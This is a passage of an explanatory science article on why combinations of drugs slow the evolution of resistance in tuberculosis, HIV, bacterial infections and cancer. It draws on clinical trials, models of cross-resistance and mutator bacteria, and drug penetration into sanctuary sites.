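By the mid-1990s doctors also had protease inhibitors, which block a different viral enzyme and leave new particles unable to infect cells. In the Merck 035 trial, published in 1997, Roy Gulick and colleagues tested one of them, indinavir, in 97 patients who had all taken zidovudine for at least six months. The patients received indinavir alone, zidovudine with lamivudine, or all three drugs.

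After 24 weeks, virus levels in the blood had fallen below 500 copies per milliliter in 28 of 31 patients on three drugs, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone, and none of 30 on zidovudine and lamivudine. The trial doesn't show that two drugs are worse than one, because many of the patients probably already carried virus with some zidovudine resistance, and lamivudine would then have provided most of the effect in the two-drug group. Gulick's team later offered all three drugs to everyone, but the patients who had started on one or two did worse in the long run than those who had taken all three from the beginning.

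Feder and colleagues explain triple therapy in terms of how many new viruses one infected cell gives rise to. Each of the three drugs should push this number below one on its own, so a virus that resists only one or two of them still can't spread.

Partly resistant virus often became common during treatment, which would not have happened if that were always true. Feder and colleagues re-examined a trial in which 327 people took lamivudine, stavudine (a relative of zidovudine) and the protease inhibitor nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 people, or 24 percent, had resistant virus. Only eight of the 79 had virus resistant to all three drugs. In 35, the virus resisted only one drug, which was always lamivudine.

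HIV also became resistant to one drug first on other combinations. In a South African study of people taking efavirenz, zidovudine and lamivudine, 21 of those whose treatment failed had virus resistant to just one drug, and in 19 of them that drug was efavirenz. Differences in mutation rates don't explain why one drug consistently fails first. Feder and colleagues think drug levels vary across the body or between doses, so a virus resistant to one drug sometimes escapes the other two and can pick up mutations one at a time.

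Among 2,692 people in British Columbia who began triple therapy between 1996 and 2005, the yearly risk of new resistance was highest in the first year and then declined gradually, but it was still above zero after five years. With triple therapy, resistance developed in a minority of patients over several years, rather than in nearly everyone within six months, even though the drugs of the 1990s often allowed partly resistant virus to grow.

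### Why these two infections

Tuberculosis and HIV satisfy most of the premises of the multiplication argument. *The within-host population dynamics of Mycobacterium tuberculosis vary with treatment efficacy* (Trauner, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists both among the diseases in which resistance comes from mutations in the pathogen's own genes. The tuberculosis bacterium does not pick up resistance genes on plasmids from other bacteria in the body, so it has to acquire each change by mutation. HIV particles can exchange genes, but only those that the virus population already has. Mutations that protect HIV against one class of drug generally don't protect it against another.

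Treatment also reaches nearly the whole population that matters, with exceptions within the body such as dormant tuberculosis bacteria and the latent reservoir, the long-lived cells that carry inactive HIV. Tuberculosis bacteria are rarely exposed to tuberculosis drugs outside tuberculosis treatment, and HIV is rarely exposed to HIV drugs outside HIV treatment or prevention. By contrast, bacteria that live harmlessly in the body are exposed to antibiotics given for something else.

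The premise about outside supply holds less well, because people can catch tuberculosis that already resists several drugs, or HIV that is already resistant, especially to efavirenz and related drugs. These strains have been rare enough that the standard combination has worked for most patients, and doctors can test for them and change the drugs.

Other infections meet fewer of the conditions. Papaneophytou (2026) notes in *Two Worlds, One Battle* that modern drug combinations cure over 90 percent of hepatitis C infections, but that this success has not extended broadly to bacteria, fungi and parasites. He attributes this partly to gene transfer between microbes, reservoirs in the environment and infections that involve several species.

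### Stronger treatment or more mutations

When doctors moved from one drug to several, the infection shrank faster and a pathogen needed more mutations to survive. The fall in resistance could be due to either change, and none of the trials above held one constant while varying the other.

Some of the results help separate the effect of using stronger drugs from the effect of using more of them. Isoniazid killed tuberculosis bacteria better than streptomycin or PAS, yet on its own it led to resistance about as often as streptomycin did. Stronger killing by a single drug was therefore not enough to prevent resistance. Combining drugs wasn't enough by itself either, as the results with the 5-gram dose of PAS showed. In Merck 035, one strong drug suppressed the virus in many more patients than a pair of weaker ones, although earlier zidovudine treatment had made the pair less effective.

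Trauner and colleagues sequenced the tuberculosis bacteria of twelve patients every two weeks during the first two months of treatment. New mutants kept appearing in all twelve. In the eight who received at least four effective drugs, most mutations that altered a protein disappeared again, and the bacterial population stayed genetically stable. In the four who received fewer, the bacteria declined more slowly, and some acquired further resistance. These four had fewer effective drugs because their bacteria were already highly resistant. Their bacteria therefore faced weaker treatment and also needed fewer new mutations to escape it, and the study, like the trials, can't separate these two causes.

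The history of tuberculosis and HIV treatment is good evidence that an adequate combination prevents most resistance. It is weaker evidence that the multiplication argument explains why, and it doesn't support the idea that adding any further drug will help. The added drugs were usually good ones, and treatment also became longer and better organized over the same years. Crofton's team in Edinburgh eventually reported curing every patient with tuberculosis of the lungs, and he credited careful resistance testing and the organization of services as well as the trials.

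### When two drugs are enough

Two drugs can replace three or four if there are fewer organisms to mutate or if resistance to one of the drugs is harder to acquire. By the last four months of tuberculosis treatment, for example, the initial four-drug treatment has greatly reduced the number of bacteria. Kadhiravan and Sharma explain that isoniazid and rifampicin are then enough because so few bacteria remain that could become resistant.

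Many people with HIV now take only two drugs, lamivudine and dolutegravir. Dolutegravir stops the virus from inserting its DNA into the cell's own. The two GEMINI trials, whose main results appeared in 2019, compared this pair with a three-drug combination, also based on dolutegravir, in just over 1,400 people starting treatment. After 48 weeks, the virus was below 50 copies per milliliter in 91 percent of those on two drugs and 93 percent of those on three. None of the patients whose treatment failed in either group had developed resistance to the drugs. The trials excluded people with known major resistance mutations or extremely high virus levels.

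Lamivudine failed first in the 1990s, but it now has a stronger partner in dolutegravir. A single mutation usually gives HIV only modest protection from dolutegravir and often slows the virus down, so dolutegravir can suppress a virus with M184V even without help from lamivudine. Resistance depends on how many mutations the virus needs, and it can need as many mutations to escape two drugs as it did to escape three weaker ones. Dolutegravir still needs a partner, because when researchers tried it alone in people whose virus was already under control, resistant virus emerged in some of them.

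Resistance to dolutegravir is more common in ordinary care than in trials. In 2024 the World Health Organization reported four surveys of people who had detectable virus despite taking the drug. Between 3.9 and 8.6 percent of them had resistant virus, and the figure reached 19.6 percent among people who had switched to dolutegravir from an older treatment while their virus levels were high. Many of these people probably already had virus resistant to the accompanying drugs, so dolutegravir had little help from them. Most people taking dolutegravir have no detectable virus, so the share of all users with resistance is much lower.

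In tuberculosis the larger problem is resistance to the older drugs. The WHO estimated that about 400,000 people developed tuberculosis resistant to at least rifampicin in 2023. About 3 percent of new patients and 16 percent of those treated before had such resistance. The higher rate among previously treated patients fits the idea that failed treatment selects for resistance, while the new patients with resistant tuberculosis had mostly caught strains that were already resistant.

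Since 2022 the WHO has recommended a six-month combination of bedaquiline, pretomanid, linezolid and usually moxifloxacin for these patients, where older treatments took 9 to 20 months. The combination depends heavily on bedaquiline, and resistance to that drug has already appeared. Mutations in a gene called *mmpR* can cause this resistance, and they also protect the bacterium against clofazimine, a drug in many of the longer treatments. Trauner and colleagues found four different *mmpR* mutations in a single patient at the start of the study, most of them in 1 to 5 percent of the bacteria. Most of these mutants were still present in later samples.

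## When one change defeats several drugs, in bacteria and in cancer

The *mmpR* mutations in tuberculosis are an example of cross-resistance, in which one inherited change protects against two or more drugs. Where cross-resistance is possible, multiplying the odds of resistance to each drug greatly underestimates the odds of resistance to all of them.

In the worked example of an infection with a billion bacteria, the expected number of cells resistant to both drugs was about 0.004. Suppose a single mutation, arising once in a billion divisions, protects against both drugs. This mutation is a thousand times rarer than resistance to drug 1 and ten times rarer than resistance to drug 2. By the same formula, the infection would still contain about 21 cells with it, roughly 5,000 times the earlier number.

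### What independence means

Resistance to drug A and resistance to drug B are independent if a cell that resists A is just as likely as any other cell to resist B. This means P(B | A) = P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the shares of all cells that resist A and B, and P(B | A) is the share of A-resistant cells that also resist B. The share of cells that resist both drugs is P(A) × P(B | A), which equals P(A) × P(B) only if the two resistances are independent.

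If one cell in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two resistances are independent, then one in a trillion resists both. But if one in a thousand of the cells that resist A also resists B, then one in a billion resists both. Testing each drug separately would not reveal the difference. Resistance to one drug can also make a cell more vulnerable to another, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. Cells that resist both drugs are then rarer than they would be if the resistances were independent.

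Drugs with different targets do not necessarily meet this condition. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, point out that one pump can expel two drugs from a cell even if the drugs have different targets. Two drugs can also share a target, yet cells may need a different change to resist each one. The paper's example is trastuzumab and pertuzumab, antibodies that bind to different parts of HER2, a protein on some breast cancer cells.

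Independence is also different from synergy, which concerns how well drugs kill. If drugs A and B each kill 90 percent of cells and neither affects the other, B should kill 90 percent of the cells A leaves, for a total of 99 percent. This is the Bliss model, and a pair that kills more than it predicts is synergistic. But a single mutation may still defeat a synergistic pair, and a pair without synergy may take two mutations to defeat. Synergy can even speed up the evolution of resistance, as Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues (2023) note in *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, based on earlier experiments and their own simulations. One reason is that a cell resistant to one of the drugs also escapes the extra killing the two produce together.

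### Pumps and plasmids

Many bacteria have pumps that expel toxic molecules. Some pumps, such as AcrAB-TolC in *E. coli* and MexAB-OprM in *P. aeruginosa*, expel antibiotics of several classes, according to Papaneophytou. In *E. coli*, a protein called AcrR normally limits the number of AcrAB-TolC pumps. A mutation that disables AcrR lets the cell make more of them, which lowers the concentration of several antibiotics inside it at once. The protection is often partial, but it can keep a cell alive long enough to acquire a mutation that gives stronger resistance.

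Bacteria can also gain full resistance to several drugs by receiving a plasmid. In the late 1950s, Japanese researchers studied dysentery bacteria that resisted sulfonamides, streptomycin, chloramphenicol and tetracycline. When they mixed these bacteria with susceptible ones, the susceptible bacteria acquired resistance to all four drugs together through contact, without needing to mutate.

A plasmid that carries resistance to every drug in a rotation also undermines the rotation, because each drug favors cells that are resistant to all the others. Replacing streptomycin with tetracycline does little to make streptomycin resistance rarer if tetracycline selects for the same plasmid.

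### A minority that mutates faster

Resistance to two drugs may not arise independently, even when no single change protects against both. Some bacteria, called mutators, have defects in DNA repair that raise their mutation rate 10- to 1,000-fold. They can make up as much as 30 percent of the cells in natural populations, including infections.

Gifford and colleagues mixed ordinary *E. coli* with a mutator strain whose mutation rate was 80 times higher. Mutators made up 0, 6, 10 or 30 percent of the cells at the start. The populations then grew for six days with rifampicin, nalidixic acid, both drugs or neither. The dose doubled every day and first became high enough to stop ordinary bacteria on the fifth day.

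None of the populations without mutators became resistant to both drugs under the combination. When mutators were present and the bacteria were exposed to at least one drug, double resistance evolved in 23 to 62 percent of populations, depending on the treatment and the initial share of mutators.

The first drug changes which cells are left to face the second. If 10 percent of cells are mutators, which mutate 80 times faster than the rest, they produce about 90 percent of new mutants resistant to rifampicin. Selection for rifampicin resistance therefore leaves a population that is about 90 percent mutators, in which resistance to nalidixic acid arises about eight times as often as in the original population. So a cell that resists rifampicin is more likely to produce descendants that resist nalidixic acid, even though the two mutations affect different genes and neither protects against the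 other drug.

Gifford and colleagues sequenced 29 doubly resistant isolates from the combination treatment. All had mutations in the targets of both drugs, and 23 also had mutations in pump genes or the genes that control them. A simulation that left out pumps and allowed only one mutation at a time closely reproduced the experiment, so a higher mutation rate was enough to explain the result.

Double resistance appeared more often under a single drug, especially rifampicin, than under the combination. The simulations suggest that it stayed rare under a single drug, because the second mutation gave little or no benefit, whereas it took over the population under the combination. The combination still suppressed resistance best overall.

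The slow rise in dose also mattered, because for four days it let cells resistant to one drug multiply and mutate again. A full dose of both drugs from the start should largely prevent this. The experiment therefore shows that mutators can defeat a combination when the doses rise gradually, but not that they can defeat every combination. In simulations without mutators, populations had to be about a hundred times larger before double resistance evolved at an appreciable rate.

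### More antibiotics, or different ones in turn

Clinical trials have not established whether combining antibiotics generally slows or promotes resistance. Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, found 42 trials that compared fewer antibiotics with more and tested patients' bacteria before and after treatment. They could analyze 29 of them, covering 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.25, so the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds to slightly more than a doubling.

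Only nine of the 42 trials defined resistance as an outcome. Most were too small to detect even a halving of the odds of resistance. Woods and Read explain that doctors usually combine antibiotics for reasons other than preventing resistance, for instance because they don't yet know which bacterium is causing an illness or several are involved.

The effect also varied widely between infections. More antibiotics meant much less resistance in *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers (odds ratio 0.14), and in the *Mycobacterium avium* complex, a group of relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium (0.18). Both usually become resistant through mutations in their own genes, the case in which the multiplication argument should work best. In *P. aeruginosa*, more antibiotics meant more resistance (3.42), although the confidence interval (1.03 to 11.43) only just excludes no effect. The two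 eligible tuberculosis trials contributed nothing to the comparison because no patient in either acquired resistance.

Many of the trials gave the two groups entirely different antibiotics, so they did not test whether adding a drug protects the original one. In those trials, the groups given more antibiotics did considerably worse (4.73), which Siedentop and colleagues suggest may reflect differences in the drugs' strength or in existing resistance. Where the groups shared at least one drug and the analysis counted only resistance to the shared drugs, the groups given more antibiotics did better (0.39, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.81). That is probably the most relevant comparison, though the results varied widely between trials.

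The largest hospital trial of rotation found no benefit. *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2018) compared two policies in eight European intensive care units. Under cycling, a unit preferred one class of antibiotic for all patients for six weeks, then moved to the next. Under mixing, it changed class with each new course of treatment. Each unit was assigned both policies in random order, for nine months each. Monthly swabs found resistant bacteria in 23 percent of patients during cycling and 22 percent during mixing.

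The trial randomized units only between cycling and mixing, so it could not show whether either policy was better than ordinary practice. It was also a weak test of rotation between independent drugs, because the three classes it used (cephalosporins, piperacillin–tazobactam and carbapenems) all contain beta-lactams, and some bacterial enzymes can break down all three. *P. aeruginosa* and other bacteria can carry the genes for such enzymes on plasmids.

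A smaller study in a single unit included fluoroquinolones, which are unrelated to beta-lactams. *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use* followed 969 patients and also found no significant difference between the two strategies after excluding an outbreak from an outside source. During mixing, 19.3 percent of patients acquired the bacteria under study, compared with 15.4 percent during cycling.

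### One mutation and a tumor's chance of cure

A patient with advanced cancer can have hundreds of billions of tumor cells, and these cells can often escape several drugs through one change. Both facts can make drug combinations less effective. Other features of cancer favor combinations, because cancer cells do not exchange plasmids and resistant cells almost never spread from one patient to another. In these respects cancer resembles tuberculosis more than a hospital infection.

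Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, modeled how a single mutation that defeats several drugs affects the chance of cure. Targeted drugs block particular molecules that a cancer needs to grow. The team based the model's growth and shrinkage rates on their measurements of 68 tumors in 20 melanoma patients taking one such drug, vemurafenib. In the model, cells divide about once a week but die almost as often, so a tumor grows by only 1 percent a day. Any particular mutation arises about once in a billion divisions, and about 50 different mutations can each protect a cell against a given drug.

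Suppose that a single mutation protects against both drugs in a combination. Because so many cells die, a tumor needs about 14 billion divisions to reach a billion cells. Those divisions produce the mutation about 14 times, but only one in 14 of the resulting cell lines survives. So when treatment starts, an average of one surviving line already resists both drugs. Cells keep dividing as the tumor shrinks, which raises the average to 1.33. The chance that there are no resistant lines, and that the treatment therefore cures the tumor, is e^−1.33, or about 26 percent. For a tumor of 10 billion cells, the average is 13.3 and the chance of cure is less than one in 600,000.

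If no single mutation protects against both drugs, a cell needs two separate mutations to resist them. A tumor of 10 billion cells would then contain about two cells resistant to both drugs on average, and those may die out by chance. The average would be nearly 2,900 if one possible mutation protected against both.

Bozic and colleagues applied the model to 22 patients with pancreatic, colorectal or skin cancer, using scans to estimate how many tumor cells each had. The table gives the probability of treatment failure for the patients with the fewest and the most cells and for one near the middle.

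| Tumor cells in the patient | One drug | Two drugs, one mutation defeats both | Two drugs, no mutation defeats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 100% | 67.7% | 0.1% |
| 54 billion | 100% | 100% | 6.8% |
| 260 billion | 100% | 100% | 28.3% |

If even one of the billions of letters in a human cell's DNA can mutate in a way that makes the cell resistant to both drugs, the second drug loses nearly all its benefit for most of these patients. A third drug doesn't help if the same mutation also defeats it. If no such mutation exists, success depends on giving the drugs together. In simulations of a tumor of a billion cells, giving both drugs together succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, while giving one after the other always failed.

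Chronic myeloid leukemia is an example with real drugs. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz, 2009) describes a model of treatment with the targeted drugs then available, imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib. In the model, two of the drugs could do better than one, but adding the third brought no further benefit. Two drugs together can stop most of the mutants that resist one of them, but a mutation called T315I protects the cancer against all three. Imatinib alone still controls the disease in many patients. Bozic and colleagues suggest that this is because only about one leukemia cell in a thousand can regrow the cancer, which greatly reduces the supply of mutations.

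### What happens with real targeted drugs

The last column of the table holds only if no change anywhere in the cell defeats both drugs, which is hard to achieve. Human cells have their own multidrug pumps, called ABC transporters. Bozic and colleagues also cite evidence that growth factors, signals that trigger cell division, can protect cancers against drugs that block several different pathways.

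The melanoma drugs vemurafenib and dabrafenib block BRAF, a protein in a chain that carries growth signals through the cell. Doctors now usually add a drug that blocks MEK, the next protein in the chain. In the COMBI-d trial, the cancer typically stayed under control for 8.8 months with dabrafenib alone and 11 months with the MEK inhibitor trametinib added. But a single change that reactivates the chain beyond MEK, or bypasses the chain, can defeat both drugs.

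Drug combinations for breast cancer last longer but still rarely cure the disease once it has spread. According to Soyano and colleagues, hormone treatment combined with CDK4/6 inhibitors, which block cell division, typically controls it for about 24 months. If one cell in a million resisted each drug independently, as in an illustration they give, even a patient with 260 billion tumor cells would have only about a one in four chance of carrying a cell resistant to both. Yet resistance develops in nearly all patients. This suggests that the two kinds of resistance are often not independent, or that cells have other ways to survive.

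One recent combination did block particular routes to resistance. The MARIPOSA trial enrolled patients with advanced lung cancer driven by mutations in EGFR, a growth receptor. The standard drug, osimertinib, blocks EGFR, but tumors often escape it through further EGFR mutations or extra copies of the gene for another receptor, MET. The trial compared osimertinib with lazertinib, a similar drug, plus amivantamab, an antibody that binds both EGFR and MET.

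The cancer typically stayed under control for 23.7 months on the combination, 16.6 months on osimertinib and 18.5 months on lazertinib alone. In survival results published in 2025, 60 percent of patients on the combination were alive after three years, against 51 percent on osimertinib. Blood tests at the end of treatment found extra copies of the MET gene in about 4 percent of patients on the combination and 14 percent on osimertinib. They found new EGFR resistance mutations in about 1 percent of patients on the combination and 8 percent on osimertinib. The combination made both of these known routes to resistance much rarer, but most patients' cancers still eventually got worse by other routes.

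### Side effects and change without mutation

The combination in MARIPOSA also caused severe side effects in more patients, about 80 percent compared with 52 percent of those on osimertinib. In the antibiotic trials that Siedentop and colleagues reviewed, the odds that side effects would force a change of treatment were about 60 percent higher for patients given more drugs.

When side effects force doctors to lower the doses, resistance becomes easier to acquire. Bozic and colleagues count a mutation as a resistance mutation only if it protects a cell at doses patients can tolerate. At lower doses, weaker mutations would also protect the cell. If the number of mutations that defeat each drug rose from 50 to 100, the number of ways to acquire resistance to both drugs through separate mutations would quadruple. By the model's formulas, the risk of failure for the patient with 260 billion tumor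 cells would then rise from 28 percent to roughly 70 percent, even with no cross-resistance.

The model also leaves out resistance that does not require a mutation. Cancer cells can change which genes they use, switching on a different growth pathway or entering a drug-tolerant dormant state. Soyano and colleagues warn that such changes can arise faster than mutations. If one cell in 10,000 switches into a state that protects it from both drugs, a tumor of 10 billion cells contains a million survivors, however rare double mutants are. Some of these cells may later switch back and become susceptible again, but others can acquire lasting resistance in the meantime.

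### When each patient needs only one of the drugs

A combination can help a group of patients without delaying resistance in any of them. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, argue that many approved cancer combinations succeed this way. Patients with the same type of cancer respond very differently to a given drug, and a combination gives each patient more chances to receive a drug that works.

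Suppose that drugs A and B each work in 30 percent of patients, and that response to one doesn't predict response to the other. If everyone takes both, 51 percent receive at least one drug that works. Under what Palmer calls independent action (abstract, Lorne Cancer Conference, 2017), each patient benefits only from the better of the two drugs, so the 9 percent who would respond to both gain nothing from the weaker one.

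The multiplication argument, by contrast, concerns cells within one patient, who needs both drugs. Under independent action, a test that identified the right drug for each patient would make the other drug unnecessary. But if the drugs prevent resistance together, stopping one would allow the cancer to return.

According to BioWorld's *In drug combinations superiority without synergy*, Palmer and Sorger re-analyzed data from 15 clinical trials and from human tumors grown in mice, and found that independent action could explain the benefit of the combinations in most cases. One trial they examined tested two immunotherapy drugs, ipilimumab and nivolumab, for melanoma. Half of the patients on the combination lived more than 13 months without their disease getting worse, according to Harvard Medical School's *Combination Rethink*.

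Better average survival is therefore weak evidence that a combination has slowed the evolution of resistance. The combination may still have slowed it, because a trial's survival curves can fit independent action even if some patients benefit from both drugs. MARIPOSA offers more direct evidence, because the combination it tested changed which kinds of resistance appeared.

### Combinations that cure

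Independent action can't easily explain why some combinations cure cancers that their component drugs almost never cure alone. If each patient benefits only from the drug that works best for them, combining such drugs should almost never produce a cure.

Acute lymphoblastic leukemia in children was among the first cancers treated with drug combinations. In 1948 Sidney Farber reported that aminopterin produced temporary remissions. In the early 1960s Emil Frei, Emil Freireich and their colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute began giving vincristine, methotrexate, mercaptopurine and prednisone together. Vincristine and prednisone do relatively little damage to the bone marrow, so doctors could add them to methotrexate and mercaptopurine without sharply cutting every dose.

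Prednisone alone produced remission in about 60 percent of children and vincristine alone in about 50 percent. If responses to the two drugs were independent, at least one would work in 80 percent of children, and the pair produced remission in around 85 percent. Most of that gain could come from different children responding to different drugs, but this could not explain the cures that followed with longer treatment and more drugs. Fewer than one child in ten survived five years in the early 1960s, and about nine in ten do now. Separate treatment of the brain, better supportive care and more intensive schedules all contributed, so combining drugs doesn't account for all of the improvement.

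Researchers have examined the reasons for success more directly in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer of immune cells. The standard treatment, R-CHOP, consists of the antibody rituximab, three chemotherapy drugs (cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine) and the steroid prednisone. In *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019) tested these drugs on lymphoma cells in the laboratory and found little or no synergy. Some of the drugs weakened each other. For example, vincristine kills cells as they divide, while cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin damage DNA, which can stop cells before they divide.

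To measure cross-resistance, Palmer and colleagues induced random mutations in lymphoma cells and gave a million of them individual DNA tags. They let the tagged cells multiply, divided them among several cultures and treated each culture with one drug. Cells whose tags became much more common under two drugs probably resisted both. The drugs had to be used separately because in a mixture, a cell resistant to only one drug could also become more common. The team also ran screens in which they turned genes down or up across the genome.

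Few cells resisted more than one drug. This overlap was close to the lowest that theory allows, where the share of cells surviving the combination is the product of the shares surviving each drug. If each of five drugs left one cell in a hundred alive, the five together would leave one in 10 billion, even without synergy. This supports Lloyd Law and Frei's proposal, made some fifty years earlier, that doctors should combine drugs that are each effective alone and that cells resist in different ways.

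The evidence comes from cell cultures, which differ from tumors in patients. For instance, prednisone kills lymphoma cells in previously untreated patients, but its active form, prednisolone, only slowed the growth of the cultured cells. Palmer and colleagues think the cultures may have come from patients whose cancers had already become resistant to the drug.

Adding rituximab to the other four drugs in R-CHOP raised average cure rates in B-cell lymphomas from about 30 to 60 percent, according to *Monoclonal antibodies binding to different epitopes of CD20 differentially sensitize DLBCL*. At least eight later trials tested more intensive chemotherapy, newer antibodies or additional targeted drugs, but these treatments generally did not improve on R-CHOP. Some did worse or killed more patients through their side effects.

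## Places in the body that only one drug reaches

Two drugs that no single mutation can defeat may still protect a patient poorly if they don't reach the same parts of the body. Drugs differ greatly in how much enters the brain, the lymph nodes and damaged lung tissue. Where only one drug reaches an effective concentration, the combination amounts to hidden monotherapy. Missed doses can temporarily have the same effect if one drug stays in the body longer than the other.

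The multiplication argument requires every individual to be exposed to all the drugs at the same time. In a place that only one drug reaches, a mutant that resists just that drug can survive and reproduce.

### One step at a time

In *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy* (2015), Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues modeled a patient who takes two drugs that spread unequally. Both drugs reach effective concentrations in most of the body, but only one or neither does in smaller zones called sanctuary sites. Each drug has its own resistance mutation, no single mutation protects against both drugs, and each mutation slows growth a little. Pathogens move between the zones, and larger zones receive proportionally more of them. Treatment fails when a pathogen with both mutations establishes itself in the two-drug zone.

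| Pathogen | No drug | Drug 1 only | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Grows fastest | Dies out | Dies out |
| Resistant to drug 1 | Grows, but loses to the susceptible kind | Grows fastest | Dies out |
| Resistant to both | Grows, but loses to the susceptible kind | Grows, but loses to the single mutant | The only kind that grows |

The susceptible pathogen survives treatment in the drug-free zone, where it keeps producing mutants resistant to drug 1. These usually die out because the susceptible majority grows faster. But occasionally one moves into the zone that contains only drug 1. The drug has removed its competitors there, so the mutant multiplies until it fills the zone. Every member of this population needs just one more mutation to resist both drugs. Eventually one acquires it, moves into the two-drug zone and spreads through the body.

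Without a one-drug zone, the pathogen has to take a direct route, acquiring both mutations in the drug-free zone before competition eliminates the single mutants, and then moving. This is the near-simultaneous jump that the multiplication argument assumes. Nicholson and Antal, who analyze a similar model, count three rare events on the direct route (two mutations and a move) and at least four on a typical stepwise route, which includes a second move. The stepwise route can still be faster, because single mutants become numerous halfway along it.

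A susceptible cell could also move first and then mutate. Fu, Nowak and Bonhoeffer (2015), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Drug Concentrations Can Facilitate the Emergence of Resistance*, compared the two orders in a model of cancer that has spread to several organs. When mutations and moves are both rare, resistance emerges faster if cells mutate first, provided the drug slows the division of susceptible cells at least about as much as the mutation does, as practically any useful drug would. Sanctuary sites sped up resistance only when cells moved between organs fairly rarely, and very frequent movement slowed it.

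### How small a one-drug zone can be

Single mutants in the drug-free zone level off at a fraction *μ*/*s* of the population, where *μ* is the mutation rate and *s* is the proportion by which the mutation slows growth. Roughly (*μ*/*s*)² of the population then carries both mutations.

Let *N*₁ be the size of the one-drug zone and *N*₂ the size of the two-drug zone. Single mutants enter the one-drug zone at a rate proportional to (*μ*/*s*) × *N*₁. Double mutants enter the two-drug zone directly at a rate proportional to (*μ*/*s*)² × *N*₂. If treatment lasts long enough for the remaining steps to follow, the stepwise route is the more likely one when the first rate exceeds the second, which gives

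*N*₁/*N*₂ > *μ*/*s*.

For HIV, Moreno-Gamez and colleagues assume a mutation rate of one in 100,000 and a growth cost of 5 percent, so the threshold is one in 5,000. If the two-drug zone contains 10 million cells that the virus can infect, a one-drug zone with slightly over 2,000 such cells is enough to make the stepwise route dominant. With a growth cost of 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to one in 100. A higher cost makes one-drug zones more important because it affects the direct route twice and the first step of the stepwise route once.

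In the simulations, the risk of failure rose sharply even when the one-drug zone was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the two-drug zone. The zone must be larger to affect the risk within the first year, because the pathogen needs time to complete both steps. One-drug zones also favor single mutants that existed before treatment, so they can lower the chance of a cure even when no zone is drug-free.

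In the model, each zone has a sharp boundary and pathogens can travel between any two zones. In a real body, drug concentrations change gradually and some tissues may exchange few pathogens. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how small a dangerous zone can be than for predicting the risk in a particular patient.

### Which HIV drug fails first

When two drugs each act alone in some part of the body, resistance tends to develop first to the one that acts alone in the larger part. In the model, if drug 1 acts alone in ten times as much tissue as drug 2, resistance starts with drug 1 about ten times as often as with drug 2, other things being equal. So a drug that spreads well through the body can be especially vulnerable to resistance if its partners don't.

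This might explain why HIV so often became resistant to lamivudine or efavirenz first. In the trial of lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir, 36 people had virus that resisted two drugs, and in 35 of them those drugs were lamivudine and nelfinavir. That suggests nelfinavir usually failed second, although the trial did not follow each virus from one mutation to the next. Lamivudine reaches the brain better than the other two drugs, but it also stays active longer after a missed dose.

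Feder and colleagues simulated both explanations for this combination, each with 1,500 patients followed for up to ten years. In one model, patients missed doses and drug levels varied over time. In the other, patients took every dose, but less of each drug reached a brain-like zone and none reached a small sanctuary site. The researchers based the drug levels in the brain-like zone on measurements in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord.

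Both models produced resistance one mutation at a time, beginning with lamivudine. In the missed-dose model, nearly all resistance arose in the first year, and about 95 percent of the simulated patients who avoided it that year kept the virus suppressed for all ten years. Real patients continued to develop resistance after five years or more. The spatial model reproduced this late resistance, but only to lamivudine, because so little nelfinavir and stavudine reached the brain-like zone that resistance to them harmed the virus more than it helped. Feder and colleagues conclude that the cause remains unresolved and may be a mixture of missed doses and places that only one drug reaches.

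In the same trial, another 326 people took lopinavir boosted with ritonavir instead of nelfinavir. Within two years, 19 of them (6 percent) developed resistance, compared with 24 percent of those on nelfinavir. This fits the spatial explanation, because boosted lopinavir reaches the fluid around the brain at effective concentrations and so should leave fewer places where lamivudine acts alone. But boosted lopinavir also lasts longer between doses and suppresses the virus more strongly, which could also explain the difference.

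### Drug levels in lymph nodes and lungs

HIV mainly infects immune cells, and many of these are in the lymph nodes. In 2014 Courtney Fletcher and colleagues published measurements of HIV drugs in patients' lymph nodes and blood, which Jagarapu, Piovoso and Zurakowski (2020) summarize in *An Integrated Spatial Dynamics—Pharmacokinetic Model Explaining Poor Penetration of Anti-retroviral Drugs*. Average levels in the lymph nodes were lower than in the blood by 66 to 80 percent for tenofovir and emtricitabine, 94 percent for efavirenz, 99 percent for darunavir and about 100 percent for atazanavir. A patient taking tenofovir, emtricitabine and atazanavir might therefore have little besides the first two acting in the lymph nodes, and both target the same viral enzyme.

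A low concentration may still be enough, because the usual doses of many HIV drugs are well above what is needed to stop the virus. Jagarapu and colleagues modeled drugs and virus in lobules, the small units that make up a lymph node. With typical values for the drugs and mild to moderate inflammation, much less of each drug entered the lobule, but the virus still couldn't replicate there. Replication continued in a small fraction of simulated patients once lobules were wider than 0.2 millimeters, and the fraction grew with lobule size. Replication was most likely to continue when the third drug was a protease inhibitor, such as darunavir or atazanavir.

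Tuberculosis bacteria live partly in lesions, areas of damaged tissue that can be hard for drugs to enter. Feder and colleagues cite evidence that drug levels in many lesions are lower than in the blood and too low to kill the bacteria. Some drugs may reach lung cavities in especially small amounts. Two studies cited in *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* found that some lesions were, in effect, treated with only one drug.

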